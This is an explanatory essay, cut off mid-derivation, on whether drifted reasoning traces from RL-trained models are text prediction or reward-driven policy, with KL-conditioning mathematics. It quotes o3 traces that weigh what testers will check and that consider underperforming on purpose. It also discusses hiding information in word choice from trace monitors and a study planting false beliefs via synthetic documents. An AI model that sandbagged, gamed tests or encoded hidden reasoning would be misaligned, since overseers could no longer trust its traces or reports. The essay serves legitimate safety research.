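# Are drifted reasoning traces still text prediction over a self-generated genre?

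## What is a drifted reasoning trace, and what are the two accounts of it?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. In the first and longest stage of training, the network predicts each next token in existing text, such as books, web pages, computer code and forum threads. For each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. A network that has had only this training is called a base model.

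To turn the probabilities into writing, a program samples: it draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Nothing in this loop marks a task as finished. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prompted three small base models with two solved arithmetic problems and then a new one. After answering it, the models kept writing further questions, with working and answers, until they reached the length limit. Text prediction would explain this, since a page with three solved problems very often has a fourth.

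### Traces and rewards

Models do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Those steps are the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. At first users asked for them in the prompt ("let's think step by step"). Developers now train for them with reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the model's outputs and shifts the model towards those that scored well. In outcome-based RL, the score depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests.

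*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a very pure case. Engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a base model a short template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who first thinks and then answers. They sampled sixteen outputs for each question, and a program rewarded correct final answers and the placement of the reasoning and answer inside the right tags. No part of the reward depended on what the reasoning said. During training, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition.

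A toy problem shows how little such a reward takes into account. Sarah buys three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $2 each. How much does she spend? The first trace below is based on an example from Sullivan and Koller, and the other two are invented.

| Trace | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × $4 = $12 for notebooks, 2 × $2 = $4 for pens, $12 + $4 = $16 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 × $4 = $12 for notebooks, 2 × $2 = $4 for pens, $12 + $4 = $18 | 18 | 0 |
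| Notebook twelve, pen overshadow four, marinade | 16 | 1 |

DeepSeek's algorithm takes each output's reward, subtracts the average for its group of sixteen, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen outputs reach the correct answer, 16, then those four each score about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6, ignoring the credit for tags. The score applies to the whole output. As the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) points out in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, a successful output therefore makes everything in it a little more likely, including stray words.

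### What drift looks like

RL of this kind starts from a model of ordinary text, so the traces are ordinary text at first. In the middle of some algebra, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote the well-known line "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," which is chatty but easy to follow. The same model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace, which DeepSeek considered a readability problem. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether such mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people do it as well.

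OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, went a good deal further. In a transcript that 1a3orn reproduces, the model is weighing what its testers might check. "Maybe they will rely on our tests only", the trace runs, and that is a plain enough sentence of reasoning. What follows the semicolon is not:

> "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade"

The trace then repeats a few words more than ten times. Across o3's traces, "marinade" is thousands of times as common as in human writing.

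Ordinary words can also drift in meaning. In another passage, o3 uses "watchers" for the people who might be reading its trace, a usage that a reader can work out but would be unlikely to choose. Sullivan and Koller show a small model whose trace, after RL on school arithmetic, uses only common English words but confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

Their formal definition covers all these cases. Let *x* be a prompt, *P* the distribution of traces and answers that human language would supply for it, and *π* the distribution that the model supplies. Language drift is then

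LD(*π*) = E<sub>*x*∼*P*</sub> [ *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *P*(· | *x*) ‖ *π*(· | *x*) ) ]

where *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the model gives less and less probability to things people would write. Because *P* comes first in the formula, the quantity measures how far the model has lost ordinary language; Sullivan and Koller themselves compare it to forgetting. Nobody can compute *P*, so in their experiments they fall back on a proxy, namely how well other models can guess the answer from part of the trace.

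Someone who reads only o3's answers sees none of this, because the answer that follows the trace is in fluent prose. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, explains how trace and answer are separated using OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, where one special marker opens an "analysis" channel and another opens the "final" one. A parser sends the two channels to different places. The same network samples both, one token at a time, and it learned in training to keep scratch work out of the final channel.

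Training can differ a lot on the two sides of that marker. When DeepSeek later trained R1 for helpfulness, it scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The separation is imperfect, and some of the strangeness reaches users. Sullivan and Koller mention online translators for "Claudish", the clipped idiom of Anthropic's Claude models. These translators turn "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge."

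### The continuation account

On the continuation account, the trained model is still a text predictor. Pretraining taught it to continue any kind of document in the voice of any kind of writer, and RL has shifted it towards one kind of document, reasoning that ends in right answers. Where that reasoning has become strange, the model is writing in a genre whose only examples are its own outputs. It still continues text as a base model does, with each token a likely next token in a document of that genre.

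The picture goes back to *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus from the time of GPT-3. The essay compares a predictive model to a law of physics. The same law governs how rocks and people move, regardless of what the people want. Similarly, one model can continue a villain's speech and then the detective's, and it would be a mistake to attribute either character's aims to the model. janus calls the model the simulator and the characters simulacra.

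That essay was about models with predictive training only, and it notes that under RL the trained system and the agent one observes do tend to coincide. Others have since extended the idea to models that have had further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text and that later training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, where they work, tells the public that a user is in an important sense talking to a character in a story the AI generates, and that this basic picture stays true after the later stages of training. Neither source addresses drifted words such as "marinade". Applying the idea to drifted traces requires a further assumption, that RL on correct answers is the same sort of selection, only stronger and with stranger results. That assumption is natural,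 but it is the part most in need of evidence.

### The policy account

On the policy account, RL has turned the text predictor into a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which here are tokens. The trained model emits a token because outputs with that token in that place have tended to earn reward, whether or not any document would contain it. The trace is working memory that the model writes for its own later steps, not part of a document it is predicting. If people can read the trace, its readability is left over from the text that training began with.

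A fair comparison is a chess program that learned only by winning and losing. Given the opening moves of a grandmaster's game, it will play to win from there, whether or not the grandmaster would have made the same moves.

The working-memory half of the account has its fullest statement in Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval you may read the board and add a single word. You would write down intermediate results and leave out most of the thinking behind them. You might well use abbreviations, or apparent gibberish that means something to you when you next look up. A language model is in much this position, since each run of the network starts from the text alone. If *S* is the text so far and *M* the network together with the draw of a token,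 then

*S*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *S*<sub>*k*</sub> ⊕ *M*(*S*<sub>*k*</sub>)

with ⊕ for "add to the end". Nothing passes from one step to the next except *S*.

The notes need not mean what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues use the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where each term depends on the earlier ones. A procedure could add ten to every number it writes down and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still compute the sequence correctly, but a reader who assumed the written numbers were the actual terms would get every one wrong.

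Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the tokens before the answer are there to help the model, not its user. If those tokens sound like human reasoning, the model may be imitating routines in its training text. They expect that even this accidental readability could fade as developers do more outcome-based RL.

The whiteboard description applies to every language model that writes one token at a time, including base models. A base model that writes out a long multiplication in textbook style also relies on its earlier lines to get the later ones right. So someone who holds the continuation account can accept that traces are working memory, but must deny the account's other claim, that effect on reward has replaced likelihood in a document in determining the next token.

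### What hangs on the choice

Kenku, a commenter on 1a3orn's post, thought "watchers" sounded religious and suggested asking which genres of fiction feature mind readers who police morals. This is the right sort of question if the continuation account is true, because an odd word is then a clue to the kind of text and writer the model is continuing, much as "thee" and "thou" would be. Another commenter thought the obvious meaning, that somebody may be reading, was enough. On the policy account, both may be reading too much into the word. It could be there because of its effect on later steps, or it could be a spandrel, a habit that training reinforced because it happened to accompany success.

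In a second o3 transcript from the same post, the model keeps returning to whether it will be caught underperforming on purpose, then repeats three words many times. It then writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and its reasoning becomes coherent again. Read as a story, this is a narrator who breaks down and recovers. On another reading, the breakdown has a use and expresses nothing. 1a3orn guesses that RL rewards a long run of filler because it pushes the stale reasoning further back in the text, which makes a fresh attempt easier.

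The two sides also advise researchers differently. Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about the psychology of AI systems. Kambhampati and colleagues call it dangerous to treat traces as thoughts, and they cite their own study in which seeing a trace made people more willing to accept wrong answers. These positions conflict less directly than they seem to, because the first concerns the Assistant as a whole and the second only the tokens before the answer. They conflict directly when someone reads a trace to find out what a model is doing, as safety researchers do when they look for signs of sabotage or cheating. If words in traces keep roughly their usual meaning, a plan to cheat should be recognizable in the trace, but if their meaning is only their effect on the reward, a trace that looks harmless is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

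Another commenter, MattN, observed that a model about to write "a firm plan" could equally write robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. Choosing among these eight adjectives could carry three bits of information that a reader wouldn't notice. 1a3orn replied that the words already differ in meaning, and that competent English consists in using those differences. It is therefore unclear why training would build an independent hidden code when the ordinary meanings already work well. Levy and colleagues emphasize private encodings, but they also allow that so much training on human language may dispose a model to store its results in ways that agree with what the words mean.

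Whether a trace is readable is therefore not enough to confirm or refute the policy account. The answer also depends on whether "still predicts text" refers to the goal of the model's training, how its outputs relate to those of the base model, or the computation that produces them.

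## Can a text predictor have a genre of which it is the only author?

The continuation account requires a predictor to model a genre that exists only because the predictor wrote it, which is odd. Base models do a milder version of this whenever anyone samples from them, because they continue text that they have partly written themselves.

### Continuing text that nobody wrote

*Simulators*, by janus, describes giving GPT-3 an opening in which a desperate smuggler must carry a bucket of glowing radioactive material across several guarded borders. GPT-3 works out whom to bribe at the first crossing and how to get a visa, though no page in the training data contains that story. janus attributes this to language being systematic. A limited stock of words and situations combines into an unlimited number of texts, and learning to predict so many different pages favours learning the rules of combination,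 which the network can then apply to combinations it has never seen.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes more exactly what such a continuation predicts. It treats the training data as footage from a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns something in the world into tokens in the corpus. For example, a person writes a page, a crawler collects it, and a filter keeps it. Predicting the next piece of footage well requires some estimate of the world behind it. A prompt is like footage that may never have existed. The predictor infers which states of the world would most probably have produced the prompt, then continues it as if it had been in the training set.

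These imagined worlds contain only what the network predicts, and its predictions can be wrong. The paper uses Hubinger himself as an example. Given that he is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family, while a model that had learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

This still holds when the prompt is strange. If someone pastes half of an o3 trace, including "illusions" and "marinade", into a base model, the model has to spread its probability over the possible sources of such text: a faulty chatbot, an experimental poem, an article that quotes o3. A machine author is a realistic candidate. Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write a short article on the future of AI and then complete the words "This article was written by". It wrote "an AI writer", though this model had received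 further training that may have encouraged the answer. They also note that the best guess about who played an exceptionally strong chess game changed from exceptional humans in 1990 to a machine by 2022.

So a predictor can continue a machine's odd prose. The difficulty begins with the further claim, in the continuation account, that the machine is the predictor itself.

### Two objections to the simulator picture

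*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, a blog post, accepts much of janus's essay but prefers to call language models predictors. Its first complaint is that "simulating a character" suggests one definite character. The post gives the opening "NEW YORK—After John McCain was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". A model continuing this has to allow for every author and newspaper that might have produced it. The post estimates that OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a GPT-3-generation model, assigned roughly 90% probability to the satirical paper *The Onion*, but could hardly identify which *Onion* writer wrote it or in what year. janus acknowledges that a text usually leaves its source badly underdetermined.

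It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single narrator behind the word "watchers" in drifted traces, even if the continuation account is right. The word's probability could come partly from religious fiction, partly from spy stories and partly from essays about AI monitoring.

The second complaint, which is more damaging, is that a model can be very good at predicting text and hopeless at producing it. For example, we could add one token to an existing language model's vocabulary, a marker meaning "I am generating" that never occurs in the training text. We could then alter the model so that it gives this marker a probability of 1% at every step until the marker appears, scaling down the other probabilities to make room, and 100% from then on. Once the model produces the marker, it will repeat it forever.

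Consider the altered model first as a predictor. The usual measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Every real token now gets 0.99 of its former probability, so the loss rises by

−ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats per token

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For scale, a blind choice between two equally likely tokens costs 0.69 nats. The endless repetition costs nothing at all, because the marker never turns up in real text to set it off.

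The same model is useless for generating text. The chance that it gets through *n* tokens without the marker is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 37% for a hundred tokens and about 0.004% for a thousand. Nearly every long sample therefore reaches the marker, which never appears in real text, and then repeats it to the end. One could train the model to do anything else after the marker instead of repeating it, and its loss on real text would stay the same.

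In the post's second example, the loss need not rise at all. Suppose every document began with thirty tokens that were a cryptographic hash of the thirty random tokens after them. A hash is easy to compute from a text but extremely hard to reverse, so a model could check whether the sixty tokens matched but could not write sixty that did. A mismatch would be a sign that the model had written the text itself, and predictive training would not have constrained what it did next.

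A perfect text predictor would have no genre of its own, since its samples would have exactly the distribution of the training text. Real models are imperfect, so their samples differ from that distribution. The post suggests that the repetitive loops base models fall into may be an example of this difference, though its author isn't confident of that reading.

Reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens, so these examples matter for drift, and they weaken both accounts. Small errors can compound and lead a model away from human text without any reward, so a run of "illusions illusions" is weak evidence for the policy account. Such errors should also show up in samples from the base model, which anyone with access to it can check. The examples also weaken the continuation account because, after the first few words that no page would contain, the documents the model has seen barely constrain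 "what the document would say next".

### Every sampler predicts itself

Suppose RL has moved a model to traces full of "marinade", and a defender of the continuation account says that it now predicts text in its own genre. How good is it at this? Let *q* be the distribution that the text comes from and *p* the distribution that the predictor assigns. The expected log loss is

−E<sub>*y*∼*q*</sub> [ ln *p*(*y*) ] = H(*q*) + *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *q* ‖ *p* )

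The first term, the entropy of *q*, measures how unpredictable the text is in itself, and no predictor's average loss can be lower. The second is the loss added by predicting with the wrong distribution. If the text is the model's own output, *p* and *q* are identical and the second term is zero, so the model is the best possible predictor of its genre.

Unfortunately, everything that produces text is a perfect predictor of its own output. A program that prints chess moves has a distribution over printouts and matches it exactly. If it prints the same game every time, its loss is zero. A randomly initialized network predicts its own gibberish as well as anything could. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same problem in a model that comes to treat its input as its own output. Practically anything such a model writes is a valid prediction of what it would write, so nobody could guarantee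 anything about its behaviour.

The emptiness also shows up in training. Suppose we let a model *π* write samples and then train it to predict them, adjusting the weights to make each sample more probable. With ∇ for the direction of that adjustment, the average update is

E<sub>*y*∼*π*</sub> [ ∇ ln *π*(*y*) ] = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> ∇*π*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. On average the model learns nothing from predicting itself. An RL update of the basic kind has the same form, except that each sample carries a weight, such as the +1.7 and −0.6 of the earlier arithmetic example. Whatever systematic change results comes from those weights, and hence from the reward.

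janus makes a parallel complaint about a rival view. One can describe anything at all as maximizing some utility function, the essay notes, so the description is worth having only if it gives a compact account of what the thing does. The essay also says that talk of a prediction objective presupposes a "ground truth" distribution against which to measure the predictor. A self-generated genre, taken literally, has no ground truth apart from the model. The phrase therefore has to mean something narrower, with room for the model to be wrong.

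Hubinger and colleagues suggest one way to narrow the continuation account. A model given its own text might continue it as though it had been found on the internet, or might produce whatever the model would say next. Only the first is a substantive claim. It implies that a drifted trace keeps the patterns of human writing even where its words are odd, so an odd word should still appear alongside the words that usually accompany it. If "watchers" comes from religious prose, then inserting it into a trace should make other religious vocabulary more likely in the sentences that follow. If it doesn't, this version of the continuation account is wrong about "watchers".

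Another way is to give the model an independent description of the writer it is supposed to predict. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (April 2026) did this with an open-weight model from Alibaba. The experimenters trained it on about 20,000 invented documents saying that Qwen3 holds some false belief, for instance about the biochemistry of lipoic acid, and that the belief is false. They then told the model either that it was Qwen3 or that it was Claude, and asked it about the subject. If the network predicts what the Qwen3 character would say, it should make the mistake only when told it is Qwen3.

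It did to a moderate extent, as long as the mistake was harmless. The effect was much smaller when the false belief could hurt a user, and there was no effect when the documents were in the prompt instead of the training data. The experimenters consider this a negative result overall, and they acknowledge that the model may have treated "you are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a part. The experiment concerns a character's stated beliefs and has no direct bearing on drifted wording, but it shows that "the model predicts itself" can be made into a testable claim.

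### Three senses of "still predicts text"

Much of the disagreement about trained models comes from running together claims about their history, their output and their workings.

| Sense | "It still predicts text" means | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The training procedure scored the model on text that existed independently of it | The procedure scored something else, such as whether the answer was right |
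| Distribution | The outputs keep the base model's probabilities, apart from a change that follows a stated rule | The probabilities change in a way the rule forbids |
| Mechanism | The network reaches each token by estimating what would come next in a text of this kind | Where that estimate and the effect on reward disagree, the token follows the reward |

In the training sense, the claim is clearly true of pretraining and false of outcome-based RL. janus stresses that a model in predictive training never writes anything, so its output has no consequences to score. Under RL it does write, so it can avoid things that are hard to produce. The essay illustrates this with an image generator trained to make anime drawings that a second network couldn't tell from real ones. The generator always hid its characters' hands because hands are hard to draw. A predictor would have had to predict the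 hands in other people's drawings. RL gives a language model similar freedom over its traces.

The distribution sense has no content until someone states the rule for reweighting. A base model gives every possible string a nonzero probability, so any other model can be described as the base model with its probabilities reweighted. Conditioning on a correct answer is a rule with some content. In the example of Sarah's notebooks and pens, suppose (the numbers are made up) that the base model writes the plain working once in a hundred attempts and "Notebook twelve, pen overshadow four, marinade" once in ten billion. Both end in 16. Keeping only correct outputs multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the plain trace stays a hundred million times as common. If RL makes the two about equally common, it has done something other than condition on the answer. Marks and colleagues discuss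 the view that fine-tuning just conditions the base model on evidence about who is writing, and find it somewhat too strong. How closely reward training can approximate conditioning is a mathematical question.

The mechanism sense is the hardest to check, partly because nobody knows the mechanism in base models either. Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a pretrained model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics and an agent that minimizes its prediction error. They adopt "predictive model of the world" as a working assumption. Writing in early 2023, before the current reasoning models, they thought this assumption applied straightforwardly to chain-of-thought prompting but were unsure about RL from human feedback. They also argued that anyone who trusts a predictor's reasoning has to believe that it is predicting a trustworthy reasoner.

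Prediction also doesn't have to work by imitating the writer. One critic of janus's essay gave the example of a page that shows a hash and then the phrase it was computed from. The person who made the page started with the phrase, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to recover the phrase from the hash, which is much harder. So a network might solve many problems in ways that resemble no author's thinking and still be a text predictor in the mechanism sense. Evidence of unhuman computation inside a trained model would not be enough to refute the continuation account.

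### What "no document referent" means

According to the policy account, a trace has no document referent. Here, a document referent means a text or body of texts that exists independently of the model's output and that we could use to judge whether the output is a good or bad prediction. In pretraining, the referent is the rest of the page.

When someone samples from a base model, there is no actual document to check the continuation against. Sullivan and Koller's base models generated a further arithmetic problem, and no actual worksheet made that problem right or wrong. There is still a fact about how such worksheets usually continue. If a model gives 30% to a certain next word, one could in principle collect pages that start the same way and count how often that word comes next. Nobody could do this for the smuggler story, so the prediction there can only be about what would probably follow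 if such a page existed. The lack of an actual document therefore can't distinguish drifted traces from ordinary sampled text, which also lacks one.

The difference has to be whether training matched the wording to outside text. Pretraining fits a base model's probabilities to a corpus, and this shapes its predictions even for prompts the corpus doesn't contain. When training rewards only correct answers, no outside text makes "marinade" a better or worse choice than "therefore". A commenter on *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* suggests that after fine-tuning, the numbers a model assigns to tokens are no longer probabilities of what comes next, but something more like ratings of how good each token would be.

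A trace without a document referent can still go wrong, because an outcome can show that it was bad. Similarly, a shopping list doesn't predict any text, but you find out whether it was a good list when you start cooking. The words on the list still have meanings, and so do the words in a trace without a document referent. In Sarah's case, "3 × $4 = $12" is true whether or not any document contains it.

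The claim would be false of a model whose developers had trained its traces on human-written solutions or rewarded them for reading like ordinary prose. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, so it indirectly ties the traces to the corpus that the reference model was trained on. If training includes any of these, a trace still has a document referent in part.

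Suppose someone trains a fresh network on a million of o3's traces by ordinary next-token prediction. If the student learns well, its output will be indistinguishable from o3's. But the student's traces are predictions of existing documents, which o3's are not. If the student wrote "marinade" too rarely, that would be a measurable error, whereas o3 would just have had a different style if it had used the word less. janus left open whether a simulator and a reward-trained agent converge when all the simulator's training text comes from such an agent. Their outputs would converge, but their training would still differ, and whether they would compute those outputs in the same way is unknown.

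A text predictor can thus model a drifted genre as long as somebody else wrote it. The genre may not stay private for long, because once people post o3's transcripts on the web, crawlers can collect them and a later base model can learn the style like any other.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their persona model predicts anything about "neuralese", a private language that might develop in traces because it helps with the task. If the network treats the trace as the Assistant character's thoughts, the trace should stay legible. But the network might instead use the trace as a calculation that helps it work out what the Assistant will say. In that mixed case, the final answer would be a continuation and the trace only notes towards it, so each account would be right about one of the two.

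### When the prediction creates the text

Some predictions about the outside world also help to make themselves true. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. It predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. Write *F*(*p*) for the distribution of what happens once the prediction *p* is known. A self-fulfilling prediction is a fixed point, where

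*F*(*p*) = *p*

In the share example, the world still limits which forecasts can come true. A forecast of a modest fall may cause the fall, but a forecast that the price will rise a millionfold by Friday will fail however many people believe it. With a model's own trace, the equation holds for every *p*, because the trace is a draw from the prediction. Every possible way of writing is therefore a fixed point, including "marinade" as well as textbook algebra, and predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another.

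Hubinger and colleagues fear that a predictor that took its own influence into account would steer towards whatever is easiest to predict. They note that the risk grows when people feed its output back in, because it could then choose early predictions that make later ones easier. This probably doesn't explain o3's loops, even though one word repeated forty times is very predictable. Outcome-based RL doesn't reward predictability, and in pretraining the text is already written, so the model's predictions can't affect it. 1a3orn guesses that the loops push stale reasoning further back in the text, which RL could reinforce if it helped the model succeed at its task.

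The reward is also the only standard here that a model can't meet just by writing what it predicts it will write. The correct answer for how much Sarah has spent is $16, whatever idiom the trace uses. If correct answers, rather than wording, define the genre, then a trace that ends in 18 is outside it, and the continuation account includes a claim that could be false.

However, this definition makes the two accounts hard to distinguish. If a trace belongs to the genre exactly when it earns the reward, then a likely next token in the genre is more or less a token that tends to lead to reward. The accounts still differ on how the model chooses among traces that would all succeed. A predictor conditioned on success should still make plain working a hundred million times as likely as "marinade", because it is that much more likely in human text, whereas optimizing only for reward would favor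 neither.

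## Does training on reward amount to conditioning a text predictor?

In one common form of RL, optimizing for reward comes very close to conditioning on success. This form includes a KL penalty, with the base model as the reference. Take a fixed prompt, and let *y* be a complete output (trace and answer), *r*(*y*) its reward, *π*<sub>0</sub> the base model and *π* the model in training. Training looks for the *π* that maximizes

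*J*(*π*) = E<sub>*y*∼*π*</sub> [ *r*(*y*) ] − *β* *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *π* ‖ *π*<sub>0</sub> )

The number *β* is the price of moving away, since each nat of divergence costs *β* units of reward.

### The best model under a KL penalty

The divergence is the average of ln *π*(*y*) − ln *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) over the model's own outputs, so both terms fit under one expectation:

*J*(*π*) = −*β* E<sub>*y*∼*π*</sub> [ ln *π*(*y*) − ln( *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) e<sup>*r*(*y*)/*β*</sup> ) ]

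The product *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) e<sup>*r*(*y*)/*β*</sup> would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Dividing it by its sum over all outputs, *Z*, fixes that:

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) e<sup>*r*(*y*)/*β*</sup> / *Z*

Putting *Z* *π*\*(*y*) back in place of the product gives

*J*(*π*) = *β* ln *Z* − *β* *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *π* ‖ *π*\* )

The first term doesn't depend on *π*, and the divergence is zero only when *π* equals *π*\*. The best possible model's probability for each output is therefore the base probability times e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

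Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this result as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the factor e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> is the evidence, and *π*\* is the posterior. In the appendix, they assume that rewards are never positive and introduce an event, roughly "this is optimal", whose probability given an output is e<sup>*r*</sup>. They then work out how likely each output is given that event. They also suggest that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, since in their view the KL penalty is what keeps the model fluent and varied. They had training on human preferences in mind, but the algebra applies to any reward.

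In an example with invented numbers, a base model answers a problem correctly in plain wording 9% of the time, correctly in odd wording 1% of the time, and wrongly the other 90%. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Kind of output | Reward | Base model | Optimum at *β* = 1 | Optimum at *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording, correct | 1 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.900 |
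| Odd wording, correct | 1 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.90 | 0.768 | 0.0004 |

At *β* = 1 we multiply both correct rows by e, about 2.72, and leave the wrong row alone. The three numbers then add up to 1.172, and dividing each by that total gives the fourth column. At *β* = 0.1 the multiplier is e<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000, and the wrong answers almost disappear. Plain wording stays nine times as common as odd wording because both rows always get the same multiplier. As *β* shrinks towards zero, the correct rows approach 0.9 and 0.1, which is what you would get by sampling from the base model and throwing away every wrong answer.

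janus accepted this theorem but doubted that it described what the laboratories were doing. Penalties were tiny, with a weight of 0.001 in one Anthropic paper, which in Bayesian terms means updating on the same evidence a thousand times. Training also stopped long before the optimum. And the resulting models often became almost deterministic, which is not how the base model behaves under any natural condition.

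The tiny penalty is less of a problem for reasoning models than it was for the models janus had in mind. If the reward is a graded score, the tiny penalty magnifies small differences. At *β* = 0.001, the optimum multiplies the odds of an output that scores 0.91 over one that scores 0.90 by about 22,000. If the reward is 0 or 1, all correct outputs score the same, so the optimum is the base model without its wrong answers. The objection about stopping early applies to both kinds of reward.

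### One token at a time

So far the probabilities have been for whole outputs. Bayes' rule also gives the conditioned model's probability for the next token *t* after the text *s*:

*π*\*(*t* | *s*) = *π*<sub>0</sub>(*t* | *s*) × P(success | *s*, *t*) / P(success | *s*)

Both success probabilities assume that the base model writes the rest of the text. The first factor is how likely the token is in ordinary text, and the ratio is how much the token helps. The continuation account emphasizes the first factor and the policy account emphasizes the ratio, but a perfectly conditioned model uses both. The policy account requires that the first factor no longer constrain a drifted model.

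The formula also rules out spandrels. If a trace has finished a correct calculation and writing "overshadow" next would not affect the answer, the two success probabilities are equal, and "overshadow" keeps exactly its base probability, however often it has appeared in successful traces. Real training can still produce spandrels because it estimates each token's effect from a few samples in which every token shares the credit for the result. It also adjusts weights that the network uses everywhere, so a change that helps in one place can alter the wording in another.

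### A ceiling on word frequency

Conditioning limits how much more common a word can become. Let *w* be the event that a trace contains a particular word. Then

P(*w* | success) = P(*w* and success) / P(success) ≤ P(*w*) / P(success)

because the word can't appear in more successful traces than it appears in altogether. In the example the base model succeeds 10% of the time, so no word can become more than ten times as common. Odd wording reaches this ceiling, going from 1% to 10%, because in the example it always accompanies a correct answer. A positive *β* gives a smaller increase, about 2.3-fold at *β* = 1. The same inequality holds for the average number of times that a word occurs in a trace, so it covers repetitive loops too.

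The ceiling can be quite low in practice. Lambert's *Lecture 5*, from a course on training language models after pretraining, lists several recipes that keep only problems the model initially solves about 20% to 80% of the time. At 20%, conditioning can make a word at most five times as common. But the ceiling applies to each prompt separately. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, conditioning could make a word up to a thousand times as common, so a large increase on very hard problems is compatible with the continuation account.

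Repeated conditioning doesn't raise the limit either, because once every output succeeds, conditioning on success again changes nothing. An increase could compound if a habit learned on one problem spread to a second and training on the second strengthened it further, but that spread would itself be a departure from conditioning.

o3 uses "marinade" at thousands of times the rate in human writing, but this alone doesn't show that it exceeds the ceiling. That rate has to be compared with the base model's rate on the same prompts, which may already differ a lot from the rate in human writing as a whole.

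### Successful samples as training text

The optimum describes where training would end. The individual updates have a connection with text prediction as well, and this one needs no KL penalty. Write *p* for the model's success rate on a prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, *p* is also the average reward, and its gradient is

∇*p* = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *r*(*y*) ∇*π*(*y*) = E<sub>*y*∼*π*</sub> [ *r*(*y*) ∇ ln *π*(*y*) ] = *p* · E<sub>*y*∼*π*</sub> [ ∇ ln *π*(*y*) | success ]

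The average at the end is the update for ordinary next-token training on a corpus that contains only the model's own successful outputs. Basic RL is therefore text-prediction training on a self-generated, filtered corpus, with each prompt's update scaled by the success rate. Training on unfiltered samples would not change the model on average, so everything it learns here comes from the filter. The corpus also has to be regenerated after each update, because the next update needs samples from the changed model.

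*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that removing the factor *p* leaves the gradient of ln *p*. Training on this gradient maximizes the likelihood of being correct, much as pretraining maximizes the likelihood of the corpus. RL algorithms differ from this, and from one another, in how heavily they weight each problem's successful outputs. The table includes DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation.

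| Method | Weight on the average successful output | At *p* = 0.1 | At *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | *p* | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| GRPO | √( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) | 0.33 | 3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO in effect maximizes something close to arcsin √*p* instead of *p*, where *p* is the model's probability of answering a problem correctly. Both increase with *p*, so the choice between them affects how much the model learns from easy and hard problems, but it doesn't favor one correct wording over another on the same problem.

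*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also compares the two kinds of training on an image classifier. One version learned from the correct labels. Another guessed labels and learned only whether each guess was right, with an update that averaged over the correct guesses. With enough guesses per image, the second version closely matched the first, while basic RL made little progress from a low starting accuracy. This is good evidence that reward can replace a corpus when there is only one correct output, as there is for each image in that dataset. But an arithmetic problem has countless correct traces, and a reward for correctness doesn't specify which one to write.

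### Pushing away from failures

GRPO gives failed outputs a negative score and makes them less likely, which no form of text prediction does. On average this adds no new direction. Since the average update over all samples is zero, the successful and failed parts must cancel:

*p* · E[ ∇ ln *π*(*y*) | success ] + (1 − *p*) · E[ ∇ ln *π*(*y*) | failure ] = 0

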